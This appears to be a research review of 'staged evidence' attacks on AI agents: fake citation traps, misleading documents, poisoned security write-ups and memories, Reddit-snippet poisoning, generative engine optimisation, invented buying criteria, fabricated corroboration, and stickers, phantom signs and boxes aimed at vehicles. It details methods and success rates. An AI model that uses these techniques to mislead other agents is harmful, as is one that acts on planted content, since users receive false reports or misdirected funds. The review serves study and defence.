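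The second attack aims to waste an agent's effort. The agents had to write literature reviews by browsing a frozen copy of part of Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. The copy held 9,878 genuine papers. The researchers added fake papers whose reference lists led only to other fakes and, after two, three or five steps, back to the first. An agent that opened a fake paper and followed its references wasted some of its ten tool calls.

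Overall, the agents opened at least one fake paper in 59.1% of runs. In those runs, about 55% of their steps through the citation network were spent on fakes. The length of the loop made almost no difference. The quality of the fakes mattered more, with the most convincing ones attracting agents in 55.4% of runs, compared with 26.4% for those with invented journals and other obvious anomalies.

However, agents returned to the fake papers repeatedly in only 0.9% of runs. In 30.6%, the agent completed one loop and then ran out of steps, and in 27.0% it accepted the fake papers without looping. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 both listed a non-existent survey of a well-known training algorithm among the key papers in the field. In many of these runs, the trap also worked as ordinary staged evidence by convincing the agent that a fake paper was real, although Zhan and colleagues present it as an attack that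 works whatever the agent believes.

A low score in this test can also be misleading if the model rarely used its tools. Llama 3 entered the trap in only 5.6% of runs, but it opened a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of 450 runs, and 7 of those 8 ended in the trap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rises from 25.3% to 50.9% when counting only runs in which it did both.

Zhan and colleagues later repeated both attacks on five newer models, with 100 scenarios per model.

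| Model | Wrong verdicts when half the results were false | Runs that entered the citation trap |
|---|---|---|
| **2024 models** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% (rarely used the tools) |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| **Newer models** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
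| Qwen3.5 397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

The newer models gave fewer wrong verdicts, averaging 42.5% against 58.4% for the older group. They entered the trap in 72.7% of runs, the same as the average for the four older models other than Llama 3, but wasted fewer steps once inside.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content and avoiding traps are separate abilities. To test this, they trained a statistical model to predict when one attack would succeed, then used it to predict the success of the other. It scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The success of false content depended mostly on wording, while the success of the traps depended on how the agent used its tools, especially how readily it followed references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of wrong verdicts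 but still entered 58% of the traps.

The table gives little support for the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. Among the older models, excluding Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both tests and Qwen2.5 did worst on both. Among the newer models, the two that best resisted false content also entered the fewest traps. Ten models are too few to settle the matter, but either way, a developer who has tested an agent against false content still needs to test it against traps.

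POTEMKIN's attacker controls the tools, which few real attackers do. The condition with one false result in ten is closest to the situation of someone who only publishes a false page, but that page would still have to reach the top ten results. To build the citation trap, a real attacker would have to get a set of linked fake papers into an academic database.

### Judging a single document

Schlichtkrull gave 19 models from 2024 and 2025 a simpler decision. In each scenario, a model working on a task for a user received one document that a search had supposedly returned, and had to decide whether to include it in a summary. All the documents were misleading. The 60 scenarios covered six areas, with ten in each.

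Without protection, the models passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, and Command R+, Command A and the smallest Gemma 3 model shared the highest. A fact-check or a warning about the source cut the rates sharply.

How often the models relayed misleading documents depended heavily on the subject. On average, they relayed 71.4% of those about finance and 75.0% of those about health, but 97.7% of those about law, 98.2% of those promoting useless products and 99.5% of those from fake charities. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten health documents but relayed all ten charity appeals. The only rejection of a charity appeal came from DeepSeek-R1. Schlichtkrull had expected charity fraud to be a weak point because donors want to give quickly after a disaster, before reliable information about a new appeal is available online.

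Larger models were not consistently more careful. The smallest version of Llama 3.1 passed along 78.3% of the documents, and the largest passed along 95.0%. In the Gemini 2.5 family, the more capable Pro model did better, passing along 73.3% compared with 93.3% for Flash.

These figures measure a fairly weak form of acceptance, since including a document in a summary is a smaller step than donating money because of it. The models also had no way to look anything up. Because every document was misleading, the test cannot distinguish a model that judges well from one that also rejects a lot of honest material. The ranking needs caution too, because Claude 4 Opus wrote the first drafts of the scenarios, which Schlichtkrull then edited, and the two Claude 4 models were the least vulnerable. They may have found it easier to recognise text like their own. Zhan and colleagues avoided this problem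 by having Gemini write their false passages.

### Poisoned Playbooks: what an agent can check for itself

The experiments so far show that models differ, but not why a model rejects one false claim and accepts another. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) investigates why, using agents that search software for security weaknesses. These agents read researchers' public write-ups to decide which attacks to try. A false write-up can persuade an agent that a real weakness is harmless, lead it to look for one that doesn't exist, or give it a method that fails.

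The researchers gave an agent a library of 8,651 security write-ups and planted false ones, each of which took 30 to 60 minutes to write. The false write-ups contained no commands to the agent. They typically made a false claim about how other software, such as a database or a browser, behaves. The targets were 11 practice challenges, in which the agent tries to break into a deliberately vulnerable program, and 11 real vulnerabilities. The researchers counted an attack as a success if the agent's strategy relied on a claim that appeared only in the false write-up.

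Park and colleagues found that success depended on what the agent could use to refute the claim. They call this the Verification Boundary and divide claims into three levels.

| Level | What could refute the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Code-verifiable | Source code or settings that the agent has in front of it | Agents rejected the claim |
| 2. Knowledge-verifiable | Only what the model learned in training | Newer models rejected some claims that older ones accepted |
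| 3. Runtime-dependent | Only facts about other software or running conditions, which neither the files nor the model's knowledge supply | All tested models accepted the claim |

The difference is clearest for the real vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three famous ones, including Log4Shell, a flaw from 2021 that has been written about extensively. It accepted all seven false runtime-dependent claims about vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended. The remaining case concerned Redis, a widely used database. An earlier model had accepted the false claim, but Opus 4.6 rejected it and cited specific knowledge of how Redis works.

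Other developers' models behaved similarly. In practice challenges where the false write-up was the only one, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each accepted nine out of nine false claims, and Claude accepted five out of five.

The split between total rejection and total acceptance partly reflects the study's design. Park and colleagues assigned levels to the real vulnerabilities partly according to whether the agent had accepted the claim, so the levels do not independently predict the result. For the newer vulnerabilities, they also chose claims that the agent could not confirm or refute from the published description. The contrast between old and new vulnerabilities is still informative because it matches the expected effect of a data void. In the first days after a vulnerability becomes public, a false write-up may have few reliable sources to compete with.

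The agents could not check everything, but they also skipped some checks they could have made. None of them tried to find out which version of the software was running or to test how it behaved, although either step might have exposed a claim that depended on the runtime.

Park and colleagues ran some challenges in two ways. In the first, they gave the model the false write-up directly. In the second, the agent searched the library itself and worked on the challenge with its tools. A false claim about the SQLite database succeeded against all three model families when the researchers supplied the write-up. When the agent worked on its own, it retrieved the same write-up but also found code that contradicted it, and rejected the claim. Another false claim, about how a system library interprets internet addresses, succeeded both ways because nothing in the challenge files contradicted it. Supplying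 the write-up directly can therefore overstate the danger when an agent would have found better evidence by itself.

Even in the more realistic runs, the researchers gave the attacker some help by removing correct write-ups from the library where necessary, so that nothing contradicted the false one. When they allowed some contrary evidence, agents accepted false claims less often, and when that evidence was strong, agents accepted none.

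### False facts that persist in memory

An agent with long-term memory can carry false information from one task into another. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an email falsely saying that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address and later, when the user asks it to write to that colleague, sends the message to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to include instructions in the email, because keeping track of contact details is part of an assistant's job.

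Torres and colleagues tested five agent designs with four language models. The agents stored the attacker's material about 98% of the time, and it later changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. These averages also include attacks with hidden instructions.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng et al., 2025), an early study from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, examined Web3 agents, which trade and transfer cryptocurrency for their users. The researchers worked with ElizaOS, an open-source framework whose bots collectively managed more than $25 million.

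In one demonstration, an attacker sent a bot a Discord message containing an invented record of earlier exchanges, followed by an innocent question about flowers. The bot answered the question and saved the whole message in the memory it used for all users and platforms, so when somebody else asked it on X to transfer some cryptocurrency, it retrieved the invented record and sent the funds to the attacker. The transfer took place on a test network, with no real money.

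The team then built CrAIBench, a benchmark with more than 150 tasks and 500 attacks. They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, placing the same core text either in a tool's output or in the agent's memory. Against the strongest model, attacks through tool output almost never succeeded, while those through memory succeeded 55.1% of the time. The models were much more likely to act on a suspicious statement if it appeared to come from their own records. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, Princeton's account of the study for general readers, d’Oleire Uquillas adds that even when an agent asked its user to confirm a payment, it offered the attacker's address as the default.

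CrAIBench is only partly a test of staged evidence. It writes the false records directly into the agent's memory, so it doesn't measure how often an outsider could get them there. Many of the records are also instructions, or close to instructions. One changes which token the agent should buy and cites a user security policy that doesn't exist, so it is both an instruction and a false statement of fact.

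*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called "policy conformant fact injection", which relies almost entirely on staged evidence. Developers often tell agents to save anything relevant or important. An attacker writes a false statement that fits this description, and the agent stores it without any command from the attacker. Across six kinds of attack, including this one, on the agent systems OpenClaw and Hermes, the agents stored the malicious material 50.46% of the time and later retrieved it 41.05% of the time. Agents that saved and consulted memories more freely were easier to exploit.

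*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) measured separately whether a model stored a false memory about its user, retrieved it in a later conversation and acted on it. The test documents used instructions to get the memory stored, which makes this first step prompt injection, but the stored memory could be a plain false fact, such as that the user liked a particular brand. The models differed far more in how often they stored false memories than in how often they acted on the ones they retrieved. GPT-5.5 stored them in up to 99.8% of tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that were meant to influence its actions. When agents retrieved a false memory, they took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

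Most memory experiments begin with an empty or nearly empty memory, which favours the attacker. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, using planted instructions rather than false facts. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, which competed with the planted text for retrieval, that text affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks. For every system, this was less than without the conversations. But an agent performs many tasks, and with the memory system that fared worst, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of the task sequences.

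### Susceptibility and exposure

All these experiments estimate how likely a model is to accept a falsehood once it has read it. They say much less about how often a model in ordinary use would come across one, because the researchers decided that themselves. Zhan and colleagues fixed the number of false results in every search, Schlichtkrull handed each document to the model, and Patlan and colleagues wrote the false records into memory. The harm that staged evidence does depends on both quantities, roughly as

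extra errors = share of tasks exposed × rise in the error rate when exposed.

The laboratory result in POTEMKIN is consistent with staging being a negligible problem overall but a serious one for particular subjects. One false result among ten raised the error rate from 7.9% to 40.2%, an increase of about 32 percentage points. If one question in every 1,000 brought up such a result, staging would add about 0.3 errors per 1,000 questions, compared with the 79 that the same agents would make on clean results. If an attacker got a false page into half of all searches about one obscure product, staging would add about 16 errors per 100 questions about that product.

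Attackers can most easily expose an agent to planted material when they can deliver it directly. Anyone who knows the address can email an agent that reads its user's inbox, so the results of Torres and colleagues apply fairly directly in practice, at least to assistants that save what they read. A false web page first has to be indexed by a search engine, rank for the agent's search terms and look worth opening. Researchers can measure those steps only by letting agents do their own searching.

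## Experiments with agents that research the open web

Luo and colleagues divide the work of a deep-research agent into four stages. In planning, the agent breaks the user's question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. In retrieval, it runs the queries and opens some of the results. In evidence integration, it compares what it has read, decides which claims to accept and takes notes. Finally, it generates a report with citations. The agent may repeat the first three stages many times before writing the report, because what it reads in one round suggests what to search for in the next.

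Staged evidence can fail at several of these steps. The agent may never retrieve the false page, or it may read the page and favor other sources. If the false claim reaches the report, the citations give the reader limited protection, because even an accurate citation shows only that the source made the claim. Citations can also fail to support the text they accompany. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, cites a 2023 finding by Liu and colleagues that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences produced by four AI search engines.

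### Why many searches lead to the same few pages

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that on many topics, an agent's searches keep returning the same pages, so a single page may be able to mislead an agent even if it runs dozens of searches. Many of the recurring pages are user-generated content (UGC), which members of the public can add to or edit, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles.

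The researchers collected 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps, cryptocurrency and canceling an Xfinity internet contract. Most questions on a topic were rewordings of one another. Three open-source deep-research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, answered the questions using Google results and GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

To find the pages worth attacking, Zhang and colleagues calculated each page's recurrence:

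recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieved the page ÷ all questions on the topic.

OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, a recurrence of 1. STORM retrieved 48 different user-generated pages for at least two of the 33 questions about Xfinity. Pages recur because a narrow subject has few popular discussions, and the search engine keeps ranking the same ones highly even when the agent words its queries differently. The pattern is weaker where official sources dominate. On weight-loss supplements, no system had more than one recurring user-generated page.

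User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages that the three systems retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. User-generated content would probably make up a smaller share of results for searches in general, since the researchers chose topics on which people tend to ask one another for advice. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 recurring pages in common, so an edit to one of those pages could reach users of both systems.

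With commercial products, Zhang and colleagues could see only which pages the reports cited. User-generated content (UGC) accounted for 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research, which cited a single video about cancelling Xfinity 19 times. Only three of the 748 citations from OpenAI Deep Research were to UGC. OpenAI's product may have read more UGC than it cited, but the difference suggests that an attack through Reddit would work better on some products than on others.

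### WARP: a sentence added to an existing page

Zhang and colleagues call their attack Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP). The attacker finds a public page with high recurrence, writes a short passage that suits the whole topic, and posts it there as a comment or an edit. The attacker doesn't need to know how any user will phrase a question. In Luo and colleagues' ranking, this is the C2 attacker, who can alter other people's pages but controls neither the search engine nor the agent.

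The researchers built an emulator, GEOSTORM, to insert the false text into the agent's search results rather than post it online. GEOSTORM intercepted the results and added the text whenever the chosen page was among them. If the agent's searches didn't return that page, the agent saw nothing unusual.

One test asked Co-STORM for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, Texas. Without interference, its report recommended real restaurants such as Matt's El Rancho and Suerte. The researchers then added 12 words praising Sol Azteca, a restaurant that does not exist, to the search snippet of a thread on Reddit's Austin food forum. The new report still began with Matt's El Rancho, but it also described Sol Azteca as highly recommended and cited the Reddit thread. A reader who recognised the other restaurants would have had little reason to doubt this one.

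Success again depends on how often the agent receives the false text (exposure, in this setting) and how often its report then mentions the invented restaurant, product or service. No report mentioned the invented item without exposure, so multiplying the two rates gives the share of all reports that mention it. The table shows the results of adding about 13 words to one page per topic.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
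|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Mention, given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Mention, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Citation of the altered page, all runs | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of reports cited the attacker's content, and Luo and colleagues repeat this. The detailed results show, as the paper's introduction correctly states, that this range is the share of reports that mentioned the invented content when the agent had been exposed to it. Of all reports, 22–37% mentioned the invented content and 34–61% cited the altered page. Citation is weaker evidence that the attack succeeded, because the rest of the page was genuine and a report could cite it for something true.

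The systems differed partly in how they filtered what they read. Co-STORM put every snippet it received into its notes, so it cited the altered page in every exposed run. OmniThink kept only the three passages most similar to each section of its report, which excluded some of the false text.

Reddit blocks simple page downloads, so the agents in these tests saw only search snippets of about 25 words. The emulator gave the attacker an advantage by ensuring that the snippets included the 13 false words, whereas a search engine might choose a different part of the page. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the agents full Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 false words at the end. With three altered threads per topic, exposed agents still mentioned the invention in 30% to 53% of their reports. These made up 18% to 31% of all reports.

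Exposed agents mentioned some inventions more often than others. When exposed, STORM always mentioned a fictitious roadside-assistance company but never a fictitious cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that models are more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency. But results for single topics are imprecise. On the Xfinity questions, for example, Co-STORM mentioned the invention in 41% of exposed runs in the main experiment and 72% in a later one that used text of about the same length.

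After the team released a draft of the paper, moderators of a Reddit forum on supplements reported that people were already planting such recommendations. In response, the researchers tried to get Co-STORM to suggest a compound that doesn't exist. They used 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements and other compounds with little reliable evidence behind them. The agent received the false text for 99 questions (21.5%) and mentioned the compound in 46 reports (10%).

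Once exposed to an altered page, Co-STORM mentioned the invented compound 46.5% of the time, nearly as often as in the main test (50.6%). The overall rate fell from 31% to 10% because the more varied questions led to the altered pages less often. Exposure might be lower still for ordinary users, whose questions don't come from Reddit posts. A mention also isn't always a recommendation, and one report said only that some people had switched to the compound.

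### Writing pages for AI readers

The WARP attacker uses someone else's page that agents already find. Most research on influencing AI search instead studies what site owners can do with their own pages. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term in *GEO*. They wanted to help small sites stay visible when AI systems answer questions directly instead of sending readers to the sites.

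Aggarwal and colleagues assembled 10,000 queries, with the top five Google results for each, and tested nine ways of rewriting one of the five pages. GPT-3.5 Turbo then answered the query from all five. They measured the page's visibility mainly by the share of the answer's words in sentences that cited it, giving more weight to sentences near the beginning. Adding quotations raised this share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative increase of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Repeating keywords from the query, an old technique for improving search rankings, lowered it to 17.7%.

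Marketers often quote this result as a promise that GEO raises visibility by up to 40%. Martinez points out that the model had already been given all five pages, so the experiment could not show whether GEO helps an AI system find a page. None of the 45 studies in the survey demonstrated an effect on being found that lasted over time and held across platforms. Some rewriting that attracts citations makes a page harder to retrieve.

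Making a truthful page easier to quote is not staging evidence, but several GEO methods add facts, and the original experiment did not strictly require those facts to be true. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied five methods to the descriptions of 80 invented products, then used an automated checker to compare every number with the product's specifications. The checker flagged all 80 descriptions from the method that adds statistics, but only six of the 320 from the other four methods.

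Kong and colleagues also published the pages on the live web and asked ChatGPT (GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 and Grok to rank them. Each system compared six versions of a product with identical specifications and nearly identical prices. One version was written with CORE, a method that repeatedly revises text in response to rankings, including some from ChatGPT. That version came first for 66% to 76% of the products, compared with about 17% by chance. But reversing the order of the links raised its success rate in ChatGPT from 74% to 94%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same descriptions as plain text, ranked the CORE version last on average.

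Wording had this much effect when the competing products were identical. A seller with a worse product faces a harder task, especially if honest reviewers say it is worse.

### Agenda seeding: inventing a reason to buy

Luo and colleagues tested that harder task. Only nine of the 34 studies in their survey dealt with the planning stage, and none examined promoting a product by influencing what an agent decides to search for. Their attack, agenda seeding, is meant to do this by giving the agent a new criterion for comparing products.

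The test environment was a small artificial web covering 20 kinds of product, such as robot vacuums and portable power stations. Each kind had five fictitious models with fixed scores on four ordinary buying criteria. One model led on three of the four and was the correct recommendation. The attacker promoted the model that ranked third. A language model wrote 18 honest reviews, guides, news articles and forum threads for each kind of product. In a "sparse" version, which imitated a subject that few people discuss, only six of these remained for the product in question.

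The agent began with three queries, read the results, and wrote two or three follow-up queries in each later round. After three rounds, it wrote a report that ranked the models and named a top pick. The agent ran on Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or Kimi-K3, all 2026 models, with their extended reasoning switched off.

The attacker published three pages, each on a different new site, and none contained instructions to an AI. The first was a buying guide that agreed with the honest reviews and never mentioned the attacker's product, but it described an invented measurement that it claimed other reviewers had overlooked. The second was a laboratory report in which the attacker's product led on that measurement by a wide margin. The third was a technical explanation with the same result.

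In one run with Kimi-K3, the product was a portable power station and the measurement was called the "Transient Load Stability Index". The agent's first searches found the buying guide and the technical explanation. It then searched for the index by name and found the laboratory report. Its final report recommended the attacker's product, the Ampere Flow, over the Wattix Grid, although the Wattix Grid led on three of the four ordinary criteria and the Ampere Flow led on none.

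For comparison, the researchers tried two other attacks that also used three pages. In direct promotion, pages written with GEO techniques claimed that the attacker's product was the best overall. The other attack used the same pages with an added sentence telling AI assistants to make the product their top pick. The table shows how often the product became the top pick, which never happened without an attack.

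| Attack | Web | Qwen3.8-Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi-K3 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct promotion | Dense | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Sparse | 7.5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Promotion with an instruction | Dense | 10% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| | Sparse | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Agenda seeding | Dense | 22.5% | 2.5% | 30% | 16% |
| | Sparse | 47.5% | 7.5% | 30% | 28% |

Direct promotion failed even though the agents read the promotional pages in every run and cited them in at least 99% of runs. They rejected the claim because most of the other sources contradicted it.

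An invented criterion avoids this majority because honest reviewers have never heard of it. They can say that the Wattix Grid is better on the usual measures, but nothing they have published contradicts the laboratory report on the Transient Load Stability Index. The attacker has created a data void and filled it, so the agent also finds only the attacker's pages when it tries to decide how much the index matters. If it searches for the index by name, every result will mention the index, which can look like independent agreement that it is important.

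Follow-up searches helped the attack but weren't essential. The agents searched for the invented measurement in 72% of runs on the dense web and 88% on the sparse one, but they often found the attacker's test results in the first round, before they had any reason to look for them. When the researchers allowed only one round of searching on the dense web, the success rate for Qwen and DeepSeek together fell from 12.5% to 6.2%. Removing the buying guide reduced the success rate from 12.5% to 10% on the dense web and from 27.5% to 18.8% on the sparse one. There were too few runs to be sure of these reductions, but the attack did sometimes work without the guide.

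The models differed mainly in how they used the criterion after accepting it as real. DeepSeek included it in every report but placed the attacker's product in the top two in only 7.5% of runs. Qwen did so in 48.8% and Kimi in 35%. All three resisted direct promotion about equally well, so a test based on advertising claims would have missed this difference.

### HAE-GEO: fabricated agreement between sources

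Agenda seeding works by avoiding subjects on which honest sources agree. An attacker can also fabricate agreement. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HAE-GEO to measure how much fabricated agreement helps an attacker.

The benchmark has 72,039 real web pages and 154 invented brands in eight product categories, including sunscreen, power banks and baby food. Agents search this collection and choose which pages to open. The researchers added 770 false pages at a time, in three versions. At level 1, the claim that a brand is good appears on its own, usually in a personal or forum post. At level 2, the same claim appears inside a plausible guide, ranking or review with some accurate content. At level 3, different kinds of page seem to confirm one another with ratings, test reports, certificates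 and customer feedback. The brands, underlying claims and number of pages stay the same, so any difference in results should come from the presentation.

Early versions of level 3 packed a page with words such as "official" and "certified", which often made the agents more suspicious. If one page held all the support, an agent could also dismiss all of it by rejecting that page. The final version therefore spread the support across several sources.

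Ten models each answered 120 questions in Chinese. The table shows how often they endorsed an invented brand after seeing it on one of the false pages. Even calling a brand "worth considering" counted as an endorsement.

| Model | Level 1: assertion | Level 2: plausible setting | Level 3: apparent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
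| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 50.0% | 60.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 63.8% | 65.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 43.8% | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 53.1% | 67.7% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9% | 37.7% | 43.8% |
| Average | 43.4% | 48.0% | 51.0% |

The average rose by less than eight percentage points from level 1 to level 3, and two models did slightly better at level 3. Only 64 of the 120 questions had an invented brand attached, so small differences for a single model mean little. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest change. It resisted bare assertions better than all but one of the other models, but endorsed the brand in about half of cases when sources appeared to agree.

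Agents became much worse at explaining what was wrong with the evidence. GPT-5.5 scored them from 0 to 2 on whether they recognised signs of manipulation, such as reviews with a common origin or untraceable certificates. The average score fell from 1.02 at level 1 to 0.33 at level 3. Bi and colleagues call this decline the "corroboration trap".

Agents warned about fake brands and planted reviews check more, but checking doesn't remove the problem. The warning raised the share of runs in which an agent looked for and opened independent evidence about the brand from about 2% to 17%. That share was the same at all three levels, so apparent agreement did not make agents check less often. Yet endorsements rose from 28.6% at level 1 to 38.6% at level 3. Apparent agreement may have made agents less willing to change their minds after checking, but the experiment recorded only 23 cases in which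 a warned agent accepted a brand and then found independent evidence, too few to tell.

Further tests with Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B suggest that continued searching and extended reasoning do help. Both models endorsed fewer invented brands when they could keep searching than when they had to answer from one set of results, although they became only slightly better at recognising the manipulation. Extended reasoning also reduced endorsements, from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen. Luo and colleagues tested agenda seeding with extended reasoning switched off, so their success rates might have been lower with it on.

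### How far the results apply to real products

None of these experiments followed a false page from publication on the real web to the final report of a commercial deep-research product. WARP's emulator treated the false comment as having already survived moderation and been indexed by the search engine. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long a planted comment would last on Reddit. They also ran their attacks only on a model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to persuade. They were cautious in putting the false text at the end of the page, where an agent is least likely to use it.

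Search results also change from day to day. Schulte and colleagues repeated queries on four AI search engines over 45 days and, by Martinez's account, found a day-to-day overlap in sources of 0.34 to 0.42. This is the number of shared sources divided by the number of distinct sources across both lists, so two lists of ten would share five or six. A page that comes up today therefore has a fair chance of being missing tomorrow. An attacker can respond by altering several pages. In the WARP snippet tests, altering three pages instead of one raised STORM's exposure from 76% to 88% and OmniThink's from 57% to 79%.

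The attacker's pages reached the agent more easily in the agenda seeding experiment than in WARP. The artificial web contained only 360 honest pages, a basic keyword search engine returned the top four results for each query, and the agents read at least one of the attacker's pages in at least 99% of runs. The success rates of 16% and 28% are therefore best compared with WARP's rates in runs where the agent was exposed to the attack. If exposure were only 21.5%, as in the supplement test, and nothing else changed, the 28% would fall to about 6%. Luo and colleagues say their experiment shows that the attack is feasible but does not estimate how often it would succeed against real systems.

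Their survey of 34 studies found none that tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial deep-research product. Nineteen studies used simulated or offline collections, four inserted controlled material into real search results, and 11 used the live web. Nine of the 34 examined deep-research systems. Four of those nine used the live web, but those four dealt with jailbreaks, safety filters, invented references and information leaking through network traffic.

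The live test by Kong and colleagues came after the survey's literature search ended in September 2026. The test used commercial systems and real web pages, but the researchers gave the systems the addresses, so the test could not establish whether the systems would have found the pages on their own.

Inserting a false page into real search results is a compromise between a simulation and a live attack. The SafeSearch benchmark (Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds one unreliable website to the results for each of 300 test cases. Luo and colleagues report that its highest attack success rate was 90.5%, and that misinformation was most dangerous when it was hard to verify. The false page has to compete with genuine pages, but the method guarantees that it appears in the results.

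Researchers have an ethical reason for stopping there. To test a commercial product fully, they would have to publish false claims and wait for search engines to index them, and real people could find and believe the claims. Luo and colleagues propose that companies work with researchers to run tests in controlled copies of the companies' systems.

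## Experiments with physical scenes shown to vehicles, drones and robots

A false web page can mislead an agent only if the agent finds it, but a vehicle or robot observes whatever is in front of its sensors. An attacker can therefore more easily get the machine to detect an object placed beside a road or a sign placed on a roof.

The distinctions between perturbation, injection and staging also apply to physical scenes. A sticker pattern on a stop sign is a perturbation, and a sign that carries a command is a physical form of indirect prompt injection. A scene is staged if the machine perceives it correctly but draws a false conclusion from it.

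Research doesn't always distinguish adversarial patches from rearranged objects. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey by Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), groups them together because both alter the machine's surroundings, though better vision would help only against the patches.

### Stickers and phantoms

In 2018, researchers used a method called RP2 to design sticker patterns for stop signs. Depending on the pattern, a vision model either misclassified the stop sign as a speed limit sign or failed to detect it.

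Two years later, Nassi and colleagues showed in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) that driver-assistance systems could treat a projected or displayed image as a real object. When they inserted a stop sign into a digital billboard advertisement for a fraction of a second, a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the road. These phantom images are a borderline case because the camera and software correctly record and identify a picture of a stop sign, but the software then treats the picture as a sign that applies to the road.

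Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether sticker attacks work on cars on the market. They reproduced RP2 and two later methods and tried them on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Because manufacturers keep their sign-recognition models secret, the researchers designed the stickers using publicly available models.

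Attacks succeeded in only 2 of the 30 combinations of sign, method, car and model used to design the attack, a rate of 6.7%. Both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against models that the attacker had not used to design the attack.

One likely reason is that three of the four cars kept signs in memory. The researchers showed a car a sign for one second, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot, where the car still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work every time the car could detect the sign, whereas the car needs to detect a false sign only once. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, a sticker that works 90% of the time would hide the sign on only 35% of approaches, but a false sign that the car detects 10% of the time would register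 on 65%.

The memory that protects these cars from stickers could therefore make phantoms more effective. Wang and colleagues did not test projected signs, but their memory experiment was close to staging because the sign was real and was gone before the car reached it. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park and recorded what the car displayed to its driver, so the results do not show whether a car would have braked.

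### Boxes beside an empty road

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for ordinary objects that would make a self-driving car stop without good reason. They examined the planning software in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. This software decides when to drive on, stop or change lanes. The attacker could add only objects that broke no traffic rules, such as boxes beside the lane, parked bicycles or a car following behind. An automated tool, PlanFuzz, generated scenes in which the car should keep going, searched for ones in which it didn't, and found nine flaws in the planning software.

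One flaw makes driving software treat an empty lane as blocked when boxes stand beside it. Apollo 5.0 kept a margin of 0.4 metres from any stationary object. If a box stands just outside each edge of a lane 2.7 metres wide, the margins leave 1.9 metres, which is less than the car width of 2.11 metres set in the software. Autoware had a similar rule with a larger margin. In a simulation, a car running Autoware stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and had not moved half an hour later.

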